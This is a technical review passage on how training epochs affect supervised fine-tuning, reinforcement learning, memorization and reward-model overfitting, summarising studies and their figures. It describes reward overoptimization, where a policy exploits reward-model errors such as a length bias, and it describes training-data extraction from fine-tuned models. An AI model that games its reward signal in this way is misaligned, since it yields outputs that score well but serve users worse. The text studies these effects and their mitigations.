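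With written solutions and a version of this loss for 64 attempts, pass@64 after five epochs was 64.3%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary SFT, but pass@1 was lower, at 7.8% against 9.9%. The higher pass@64 is worth the lower pass@1 for a theorem prover, because a program can check every attempt, but not for a chatbot that answers once.

### Longer SFT before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers depends on the same variety. It can reinforce a correct solution only if the model samples it. With 16 samples per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If longer SFT has cut its success rate to 0.1%, that chance is under 2%, and the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

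Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, measured how repeating SFT data affects the finished model. They ran SFT on reasoning traces with different dataset sizes and epoch counts, then trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same problem. They scored every model on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO. The project used more than a million GPU-hours.

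For Mistral NeMo 12B, the SFT score kept rising through four epochs, but the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Eight epochs took four times as much SFT as two and gave a better SFT score, but a visibly worse final result. The effect was worse for Qwen3-4B-Base, whose final score fell with more SFT, although every SFT model was far better than the base model before reinforcement learning began. This depended on the choice of traces, since the same model did improve after SFT on the longest traces or on a mixture of the longest and shortest.

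A little repetition still helped. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Further passes did harm when they raised the SFT score mostly by making the model more certain, while validation loss climbed steeply.

Kang and colleagues found that validation loss predicts the score after reinforcement learning well, even though it is a poor guide to the SFT score. The earlier results on reasoning traces had seemed to rule out such a use. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure taken after SFT and the final score, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order.

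| Measure after SFT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Confident mistakes probably account for the difference. They raise validation loss sharply and are hard for reinforcement learning to undo, but they don't lower pass@1 if the model would have got those problems wrong anyway. The correlations come from only 16 Llama and 10 Mistral models, all tested on mathematics. Validation loss also can't rank models trained on different datasets, because some text is harder to predict. Pass@64 can compare such models, but it requires at least 64 samples per test problem.

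Kang and colleagues suggest dropping any model with both a lower SFT score and a higher validation loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@k at a large k. This takes far less time than running reinforcement learning on every candidate, which took them up to five days per run.

Reinforcement learning is unlikely to restore variety that SFT has removed. In a simplified problem with several equally good strategies and one bad one, Dang, Baek and colleagues proved that two common algorithms end up using a single good strategy unless a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. With that penalty, one of the algorithms kept the good strategies in their original proportions, so a strategy that was rare after SFT stayed rare. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from averaged weights than when it started from the last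 SFT checkpoint or an early one.

### Reciting the training data

To test whether a model has memorized a training example, researchers usually give it the beginning and have it continue with the most likely token at each step. If the continuation matches the original exactly, the model has memorized that passage.

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) tested for memorization after every epoch of fine-tuning. They trained models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples per dataset. The models received 12 to 20 tokens of an example and had to reproduce the next 20. Memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before validation loss or the task score reached its best value. A developer who stops at the best score can therefore already have a model that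 leaks training text.

Larger models memorized more. Without any countermeasure, Pythia memorized 12.2% of examples at 2.8 billion parameters and 21.8% at 12 billion, while Llama 3 70B memorized 25.7%. Medical text was among the most exposed categories, which is a concern for anyone who fine-tunes on patient records. Questions and named entities were also among the most exposed, probably because text in all three categories is full of repeated templates.

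Invented texts give a cleaner measurement of memorization because no model can have seen them before. *FictionalQA* (2025) mixes invented documents with ordinary web text during training and tests whether models can reproduce the last 50 tokens of each document. Exact matches were close to zero before training and stayed there for held-out documents, but they rose with the number of epochs for the training documents. The strongest models eventually memorized the endings of all the training documents.

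Models that don't write from left to right can also leak their training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, which fills in missing tokens anywhere in a text, on emails from the energy company Enron. Attacks recovered almost nothing before this fine-tuning. After five epochs, the best of four attacks had a recall of more than 6%, and the others reached about 2%.

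These figures make the stopping rule for reasoning traces look riskier. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend training until token accuracy is close to 100%, which took about 16 epochs whether the set had 200 traces or 3,200. If errors were spread evenly, a model with 99.9% token accuracy would reproduce a typical 20-token passage about 98% of the time. A model trained to that point can reproduce most of its training set. This hardly matters for published mathematics problems, but it makes the method unsuitable for confidential documents unless the developer removes the sensitive parts first.

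Slack and Al Moubayed propose an earlier stopping point. After each epoch they measure how many sequences of four to six tokens the model's continuations share with the real text. This overlap tends to be high in the epoch before the model memorizes a passage completely, so it works as a warning. Stopping once the average overlap passed 20% cut memorization in Llama 3 70B from 25.7% to 11.6%. They call the loss of performance minimal, but in their results it averages about 8 points across the models.

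Adding a penalty to the loss worked better. The penalty applies when the model becomes much more confident in a short sequence than the original model was. For Llama 3 70B, it reduced memorization to 7.4%, but the task score was 5 points below the best run. An existing method called goldfish loss, which leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss, reduced memorization to 8.3% with about the same drop in task score. No method brought memorization to zero, so a developer with private data still has to test the finished model for leaks.

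## Why reward models overfit after one epoch

A model can often train on its SFT data for several epochs before its responses get worse, but reward models usually overfit sooner. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model, changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for multiple epochs quickly caused an obvious rise in validation loss.

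Other teams ran into the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an attempt to train the reward model and the policy as one shared network. There were at most 60,000 samples for the reward model and two million episodes for the policy, so the reward model needed many epochs to keep pace, which made it overfit. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward model performance on a second epoch. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data, first on about four million lower-quality samples and then on 350,000 better ones. In some later sweeps, however, two epochs worked better than one.

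### The Bradley–Terry loss

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects these scores to people's choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches. If the preferred response has score r_w and the rejected one r_l, the probability of that preference is

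$$P = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r_w - r_l$$

Only the gap d matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1+e^{-d}\right)$$

The loss on one pair is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.049 at 3 and 0.0067 at 5. It never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers it further.

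Suppose a developer trains on a single comparison over and over. Each step widens the gap by η/(1 + eᵈ), where η is the step size. If the gap starts at zero and the steps are small, then after t steps

$$d + e^{d} = 1 + \eta t$$

The gap is about 2.2 when ηt is 10, 4.6 when it is 100 and 6.9 when it is 1,000. It therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, more and more slowly but without limit. (DPO's loss has the same property.)

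As with token predictions, a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small improvements in the validation loss. If the model scores the rejected response in a held-out pair 5 points above the preferred one, the loss on that pair is about 5. Ranking a pair correctly lowers its loss by at most 0.69 compared with giving both responses the same score.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers that can fit all their training labels. The weights grow as the logarithm of the number of steps. If the solution the classifier approaches gets even one validation example wrong, validation loss eventually grows at least that fast too. The error rate can fall at the same time. In their experiment with an image classifier, validation loss rose from 0.52 after 50 epochs to 1.18 after 4,000,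 while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

To tell whether a reward model has become worse at ranking, developers need to measure its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained one-billion-parameter reward models for three epochs on two sets of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. Validation loss and accuracy were both best after the first epoch. By the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. But *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length, reports that accuracy did not fall significantly after five epochs. The drop in accuracy seems smaller and less consistent than the rise in loss.

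Overconfidence can do harm even when accuracy doesn't drop. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the reward score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Doubling every score gap has the same effect on the best policy as halving that penalty, so a reward model with inflated gaps lets the policy move further from the reference model.

### Repetition inside a single epoch

A reward model can overfit before it finishes its first epoch because each response appears in several pairs. If a contractor ranks nine responses, the ranking produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all of InstructGPT's pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it caused the reward model to overfit.

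They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them. Validation loss and accuracy both improved considerably. Training also took less compute, because the model could score each of the nine responses once and reuse the result, instead of scoring 72 responses for 36 separate pairs.

Both setups use the same number of labels, but the labels' effects combine differently. Suppose all nine responses start with equal scores, and each score can move independently. One update on all 36 pairs then changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. The top response has eight wins, so its score rises the most. The middle one has four wins and four losses, so its score stays the same, and the bottom one's score falls the most. If the pairs arrive separately, the model updates on each one in turn and has eight chances to learn something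 peculiar to each response's wording.

The 36 labels also come from one contractor's judgment. If the contractor mistakenly ranks a poor response first, up to eight labels are wrong, and they all push that response's score up.

The comparison does not show how much of the damage came from recurring texts, because shuffling may also have changed the number of updates. With the fix, a batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 pairs. If the shuffled run used fewer pairs per batch, it made more updates in its one epoch. Running both arrangements with the same number of pairs per update would separate the two causes.

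### One wrong label among a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the overfitting to comparisons that are too rare for their random errors to average out. Its simplest example has three options and no language model. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 each have a true reward of 0. The data contains 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one comparison of options 1 and 3.

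People make random errors at the rate given by the Bradley–Terry model, so option 1 beats option 2 in each comparison with a probability of 73%. Over 1,000 comparisons, it wins about 731 times, and the best-fitting reward gap is ln(731/269), or 1.0, which matches the true gap. The other 269 or so labels favor option 2, which keeps the fitted gap from growing further.

Option 3 appears in only one comparison, which it has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, no other comparison contradicts the result, so the loss keeps falling as option 3's score rises above option 1's. A fully fitted reward model therefore prefers option 3 by an unlimited margin. A policy that maximizes this reward chooses option 3 and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1. This is a small example of overoptimization, in which the reward score rises while true quality falls.

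The reward model overfits even if the single label is right. Option 1's score then rises above option 3's without limit, even though option 3 would win 27% of new comparisons. The expected loss on a new comparison of these two options is 0.58 at the correct gap of 1, 1.35 at a gap of 5 in the right direction, and 3.66 at a gap of 5 in the wrong direction.

Zhu and his co-authors turn the example into a theorem. For any number of comparisons n above 500, they construct a three-option problem in which full fitting makes the expected loss on new data arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 0.09. Each comparison has a 1/n chance of involving option 3, so the chance that exactly one does is

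$$n \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \ge 0.36$$

The chance that this one label is wrong is at least 0.26, and 0.36 × 0.26 is just over 0.09. This figure understates overfitting, since a correct label also leads to an unlimited gap. It better supports the claim that the policy ends up with the wrong option.

The theorem describes complete fitting, which no real run reaches. With 1,000 comparisons in the training set, only one in 1,000 new comparisons would involve option 3. The wrong gap would have to reach about 137 to raise the average loss by 0.1. If the gap grows logarithmically and the step size is one, that would take around 10⁵⁹ steps. One rare comparison therefore cannot explain why a reward model gets worse on its second epoch.

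Many rare comparisons could together cause overfitting, because they make up a large share of the data. Preference datasets often contain many rare comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) write in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response is typically compared with another only once. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a larger version of their problem, with 10 or 20 options and only 60 comparisons. Ordinary training overfitted when they averaged the test loss over all pairs of options, which gives rare pairs more weight. They used only one random seed.

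### Why the first gradient step is safer

If all the options start with the same score, one gradient step on the whole dataset changes each score in proportion to the option's net wins (its wins minus its losses). The table shows this for the three-option example when the rare label is wrong.

| Option | True reward | Wins | Losses | Net wins | Score after full fitting, with option 1 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
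| 1 | 1 | 731 | 270 | +461 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 269 | 731 | −462 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Unlimited |

After one step, option 1 is far ahead and option 3 has hardly moved, because a single comparison can contribute only one net win. Fitting the data fully puts option 3 ahead of option 1. The rare label gains influence only through repetition, as the gap between the frequently compared options settles and the gap from the single comparison keeps growing.

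Ranking by net wins is crude, though. An option that wins all ten of its comparisons is probably better than one that wins 520 of 1,000, but it ranks lower, with 10 net wins to the other's 40. One step protects against rare errors by favoring options that have been in many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may still be far from the true rewards.

Real training also takes many steps per epoch. InstructGPT's reward model made over 500 updates in its single epoch, and the scores were no longer equal by the later ones, so the result applies only loosely to real training. Each label can move the model once in the first epoch and again in the same direction in later epochs.

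### Softer labels after each epoch

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called iterative data smoothing. It starts with ordinary labels, where y is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each epoch of training, the developer replaces every label with a mixture of its old value and the model's current prediction:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,y_{\text{old}} + \beta\,P_\theta(\text{first response preferred})$$

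Suppose β is 0.7, the value they used for language models. If the first response won and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.94, and rises if the gap grows wider. If the model disagrees with the label and gives a probability of 0.4, the new label is 0.58 and the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.32.

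The method works best when the labels change at a moderate speed. If two options have been compared many times, their scores should reach the right gap before the labels change much. With few comparisons, the labels should move towards the model's uncertain prediction before the scores move far, so that the rare comparison has little effect and the gap between the scores stays near zero.

The team trained reward models of 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters on HH, a dataset of response pairs compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. They first replaced the human labels with labels sampled from the predictions of a six-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth. The models began to overfit after one to two epochs of ordinary training, but with iterative smoothing their test loss fell and then levelled off.

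They then used each reward model to train a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO. For ordinary training, they used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, so the reward model had not overfit for many epochs. The policy's true reward still began to fall within a few thousand steps, whereas it kept rising with iterative smoothing. On a second dataset, of Reddit post summaries, ordinary training reduced test accuracy much less than on HH, but the policies' true rewards still differed significantly.

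These results support the method more than the explanation. The analysis assumes that labels for common comparisons hardly change during the run, but with β at 0.7, only 9% of the original label remains after two updates. The developers also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch to guard against bad new labels. If they did this only with iterative smoothing, some of its advantage comes from the restored checkpoints.

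Too much smoothing is also a problem. Zhu and colleagues proved that if training keeps updating both the scores and the labels until neither changes, all the options end up with equal scores. They tried a variant that avoids this problem in theory, but it did worse in preliminary experiments and also overfitted.

Label smoothing, a simpler remedy, provides some independent evidence that unlimited gaps cause part of the problem. It replaces every label of 1 with a fixed value below 1, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap, such as 2.2 for a label of 0.9. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) applied label smoothing to a music reward model that trained first on machine-made labels and then on human ones. During the first stage, accuracy on human preferences stayed within about a point of 75.3% from 2,000 to 20,000 steps. Without smoothing, it depended more on when training stopped. After the second stage,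 accuracy at judging musicality was 77.8% with smoothing and 75.2% without. The team still stopped training early, at 1.5 epochs, to avoid overfitting to specific patterns.

Cohere also trained on soft labels, but reports that reward models tend to collapse on a second epoch. Some of its labels were so close to 1 that they would have done little to limit the reward gaps. The most trusted labels were 0.999, for which the loss is lowest at a gap of 6.9.

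### Responses that share features

The three-option example gives every option its own score, which changes only when that option appears in a comparison. A real reward model has to compute all its scores with the same weights. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, which is plenty of data to estimate a separate score for each model. A preference dataset with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons, far below the minimum of roughly N ln N needed to estimate N scores separately. Separate scores would also provide no way to score a new response.

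A simplified calculation shows how the shared weights spread the effect of each label. Let h be the vector that represents a response just before the last layer, and let the score be a weighted sum of its entries. One gradient step on a pair with gap d, changing only the last layer, widens the gap of any other pair by

$$\frac{\eta}{1+e^{d}}\,\left\langle h_w-h_l,\; h'_w-h'_l\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and the primes mark the other pair. The step changes the other pair's gap a lot if the preferred and rejected responses differ in similar ways in both pairs. For example, if the preferred response is more polite in both, the model also learns about one pair from the other's label.

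This means that other pairs partly counteract most wrong labels, even if each response appears only once. For example, a label that mistakenly favors a rude answer conflicts with many pairs in which people preferred the polite one. No other pair counteracts a wrong label when the difference between the responses is peculiar to that pair, such as an unusual phrase. If option 3 is read as a rare feature instead of a rare response, most of the argument still holds. Zhu and colleagues did not test this version of the argument.

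How fast a gap grows then depends on more than the number of comparisons. For the trained pair itself, the dot product is the squared distance between the two representations. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that gradients in reward models grew with this distance, even among pairs with the same prediction error. Reasoning pairs, which may differ only in one decisive mistake, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Repeated passes should therefore widen the gap faster between responses that look very different than between responses that differ subtly.

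### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues tested memorization directly. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that 20 models trained on each pair and five did not. They then measured how much more probability the 20 models gave to the human label than the other five did. Training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, a sign that the models had memorized pairs from the previous one.

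The models mainly memorized pairs in which people had a strong preference. This fits the shape of the loss, because the model can keep widening the gap between the two scores on an easy pair without contradicting other labels. One would not expect it if the problem were mostly rare and doubtful labels. For PRISM, the loss explicitly favored wider gaps on such pairs, but the same pattern appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not.

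The models also relied on shortcuts, tending to give higher scores to longer responses and to those that complied with the request, so they had to memorize the pairs in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. On PRISM, memorization also depended strongly on which of 21 language models had written the responses. Verhoeven and colleagues measured these effects only after three epochs, so the results do not show how large they would be after one.

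The three-option theory does not include shortcuts of this kind. It assumes that every label is right on average and that more comparisons always bring the scores closer to the truth. But if labellers favor long responses regardless of quality, more comparisons will only reinforce the reward model's bias toward length. Zhu and colleagues concede that bias may contribute to overfitting along with random error. Their experiments could not measure how much bias contributes, because the same model defined the truth and generated the training labels.

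Iterative smoothing may strengthen such a bias. Suppose people correctly prefer a short answer, but after one epoch the reward model gives that preference a probability of only 0.3 because the other answer is longer. With β at 0.7, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which barely favors the short answer. A mistaken label with the same prediction would change in the same way. To tell correct labels from mistaken ones, a developer needs new judgments of that pair, or more pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

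## Reward models trained for two or more epochs

Most developers train reward models for one epoch, but the evidence for a strict one-epoch limit is weaker than this practice suggests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared one, two and three epochs and found that a second epoch often helped at a moderate learning rate, while a third added little.

### How one epoch became the convention

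The convention of training reward models for one epoch goes back at least to InstructGPT, whose reward model quickly overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues trained it for several epochs. A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the team "typically" used a single epoch. The benefit it mentions is that, if a model trains on each pair only once at a fixed learning rate, its accuracy partway through the run is roughly what it would have reached with a smaller dataset.

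In 2023, Meta trained the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models for one epoch because its earlier experiments had shown that longer training could lead to overfitting. This is a milder warning than OpenAI's. Meta had also collected more than a million comparisons, so one epoch at 512 pairs per batch probably took a few thousand updates, compared with about 500 for InstructGPT.

Other teams used validation results to choose the number of epochs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and co-authors trained each reward model until its accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. The five-epoch runs mentioned earlier, in which accuracy held up, were only for a separate analysis. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trained LoRA reward models for two epochs, because validation loss levelled off in the second and did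 not improve in a third. The team used one epoch when training all the weights, since they considered full training more prone to overfitting.

Reward models may be trained for two epochs for reasons other than performance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) trained models on only helpfulness or only harmlessness data for two epochs and models on both for one, which gave all the models roughly the same number of gradient steps.

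Malik and colleagues note that developers trained several recent reward models for two or more epochs but did not discuss any experiments behind the choice. Malik and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments.

### One, two and three epochs compared

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth category, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow.

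Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models in all. Their first comparison of epoch counts started from two models, Tülu 3 8B after SFT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used two preference datasets, Tülu's 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and Skywork's 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Starting model | Preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
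|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu | 1e-6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu | Tülu | 3e-6 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu | Tülu | 2e-5 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu | Skywork | 3e-6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tülu | 3e-6 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two epochs gave the best score in four of the five setups, and three epochs never did. At the highest learning rate, each additional epoch lowered the score. Elsewhere in the results, two reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so a difference of about one point could be chance. The second epoch therefore gave a clear gain only in the first two rows.

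Part of the gain from a second epoch may come from making more updates. Two epochs at a learning rate of 1e-6 scored almost the same as one epoch at 3e-6, which suggests the single epoch at the lower rate had trained too little. But two epochs at 3e-6 did better than one epoch at any of the three rates, so a higher learning rate did not fully replace the second epoch.

The Qwen average combines two opposite changes. With the second epoch, the Ties score rose from 47.5 to 62.4, while the mean of the other five categories fell from 66.6 to 64.0. A developer who cares mainly about picking the correct response would have stopped training after one epoch.

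Adding new data helped more than a second epoch. With the Tülu starting model and a learning rate of 3e-6, one epoch on the Tülu and Skywork pairs combined scored 67.9, compared with 63.5 for two epochs on the Tülu pairs alone. The combined run also processed fewer pairs, about 350,000 compared with 540,000 counting repeats. However, one epoch on the 80,000 Skywork pairs alone scored 65.6, so those pairs seem to be unusually useful for this benchmark. The comparison is therefore not a clean test of repetition against new data.

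Malik and colleagues then dropped three-epoch training, continued with one and two epochs, and added more starting models, including Llama 3.1 and later versions of Tülu 3. They list the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data, and eight of these 18 reward models were trained for two epochs. The split is nearly even, which suggests that developers should try both.

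The number of epochs also matters much less than the choice of data. The best Llama 3.1 8B reward model in these experiments scored 72.8, while a Llama 3.1 8B reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) scored 84.1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used human-verified labels to guide labelling by language models, and seems to have trained for only one epoch.

### Policies trained with these reward models

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark may still give a poor training signal, so Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Every policy started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests of abilities such as mathematics and instruction following. They also used the reward models for best-of-16 sampling, in which the policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one.

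Four pairs of reward models have listed settings that differ only in the number of epochs, not counting models deliberately trained on flipped labels.

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu after RL, both datasets | 1e-6 | 1 | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tülu after RL, both datasets | 1e-6 | 2 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
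| Tülu after SFT, Tülu data | 1e-6 | 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tülu after SFT, Tülu data | 1e-6 | 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tülu after SFT, Tülu data | 2e-5 | 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu after SFT, Tülu data | 2e-5 | 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu after SFT, Skywork data | 3e-6 | 1 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tülu after SFT, Skywork data | 3e-6 | 2 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that training a reward model for several epochs does not inherently hurt the policy. Their strongest evidence is the pair of reward models trained at a learning rate of 2e-5. Three epochs at this high rate clearly lowered the reward model's benchmark score, yet the policy trained with it scored 60.2, about as high as the other policies.

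Still, the policy trained with the longer-trained reward model scored slightly lower in all four pairs. Two reward models with identical listed settings produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, a difference of 0.8 points, and only the last pair's drop of 1.5 points is larger. Four pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but they provide no evidence that the higher benchmark scores from a second epoch lead to better policies after PPO.

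Using a reward model from the same family as the policy mattered far more. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it reached 54.5, barely above its starting point.

### Accurate rankings with extreme scores

A score gap of 0.1 counts the same as a gap of 10 in ranking accuracy, so accuracy can remain steady over several epochs while the gaps keep growing.

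Best-of-16 sampling is equally insensitive to the size of the gaps, because the reward model only has to put the best response first. Reinforcement learning does depend on their size. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the policy that best balances reward and penalty gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

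Here r is the reward score and π_ref is the reference model. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses. With a score gap of 0.1, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring response about 7 times as often as the other. If further epochs widen the gap to 0.3, it does so about 400 times as often. The wider gap is harmless if the reward model has ranked the two responses correctly, but if it has ranked them wrongly, the policy almost stops writing the better one. PPO runs move towards this optimum but stop before they reach it.

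Meta's experiments show that accuracy can reveal very little about the spread of scores. Its labellers rated how strongly they preferred a response, and Meta changed the loss to require a wider gap when the preference was strong:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1+e^{-(d-m)}\right)$$

The margin m was as high as 3 for the strongest preferences, so those pairs needed a score gap of 3 to reach the loss that equal scores would give without a margin. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%, while the reward scores split into two groups, one high and one low. Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes. This kind of margin widens the gaps between scores, so it does not guard against extreme scores.

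Score gaps also grow at different rates for different pairs. *A Long Way to Go* averaged each training pair's gap over the second to fifth epochs. Most gaps stayed near zero. The large ones were mostly on pairs where the reward model favored the longer response, including pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. A policy trained on such scores gets its strongest signal from length, even if the reward model's overall accuracy looks acceptable.

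The Ties category directly tests the relative size of score gaps. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. With Tülu as both starting model and data, the Ties score rose from 51.7 to 56.1 and then 58.2 over three epochs at a learning rate of 3e-6. At 2e-5, it fell from 40.3 to 35.8 and then 31.1. Extra epochs at a moderate rate therefore did not make the model's preferences among equally good answers more arbitrary. However, multiplying every score by ten would leave the Ties score unchanged, so the test can't detect whether all the gaps have grown by the same factor.

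### Overfitting and overoptimization

Overfitting shows up on held-out preference pairs similar to the training data, while overoptimization shows up later, when the policy has learned to write responses that the reward model scores too highly. A reward model that hasn't overfitted can still cause overoptimization, because the policy's new responses may be quite unlike anything in the preference data. In the experiments on iterative data smoothing, for example, the policies' true reward declined even though the reward model was the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss.

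*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence that validation loss is a poor warning sign. The researchers trained small reward models for five epochs on preferences generated by a seven-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the true standard of quality. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy then wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one the small model scored highest.

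Five 44-million-parameter reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, had slightly different validation losses. The one with the highest loss caused no overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so this doesn't rule out a relationship between validation loss and overoptimization when a reward model has overfitted badly.

More epochs could plausibly make overoptimization worse, since wider gaps weaken the penalty that holds the policy back, but these experiments don't test that directly. Coste and colleagues used five epochs for every reward model. Malik and colleagues varied the number of epochs but report each policy's best intermediate checkpoint, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would get the same score as one that stayed at its peak.

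A direct test would be to train reward models for one, two and five epochs on the same pairs, then use each to train a policy with the same penalty. The test would compare the policies' true reward throughout each run, at equal distances from the starting policy. Repeating it with all reward scores rescaled to the same spread would show how much of any harm came from inflated score gaps alone.

### Safeguards

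Early stopping is the easiest way to limit overfitting, and the results above support using held-out data to choose between one and two epochs. Validation loss and accuracy should both inform that choice, because overconfidence can raise loss without lowering accuracy. Early stopping protects much less against overoptimization.

Label smoothing limits how far the gap on each pair can usefully grow, and it made the music reward model described earlier less sensitive to when training stopped. During reinforcement learning, developers can also subtract a running average from each score and divide by a running standard deviation. This cancels growth that affects all the gaps equally, but it doesn't correct uneven growth, including a preference for length.

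Singhal and co-authors tested this rescaling on three datasets. The resulting policies gave shorter responses than those from ordinary PPO, but a simulated judge preferred them in only 49%, 46% and 41% of comparisons. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked less reliably. On two of the datasets the reward did not increase during training, and on the third the judge preferred the new policy in only 44% of comparisons.

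*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* regularizes the reward model by adding a text-generation loss to the preference loss, so that the model keeps more of what it learned as a language model. In one experiment with a two-billion-parameter model, a reward model trained with a version of this method beat an ordinary one on preference data unlike the training data, provided the team tuned the weight of the added loss.

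Ensembles have stronger evidence against overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same pairs and tried three ways of combining their scores. The first takes the mean and the second takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(r)$$

Suppose four of the models give a response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another response 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because of one model's high score. The second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2. With λ at 0.5, the second also scores higher under the disagreement penalty, which reduces the first response's score to 1 and leaves the second's at 2.5.

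The team flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. When the 44-million-parameter models selected from up to 12,500 responses, using the mean still led to overoptimization, but the other two methods prevented it. All three improved final quality by about 75% over the average single reward model, compared with about 30% when the labels were correct.

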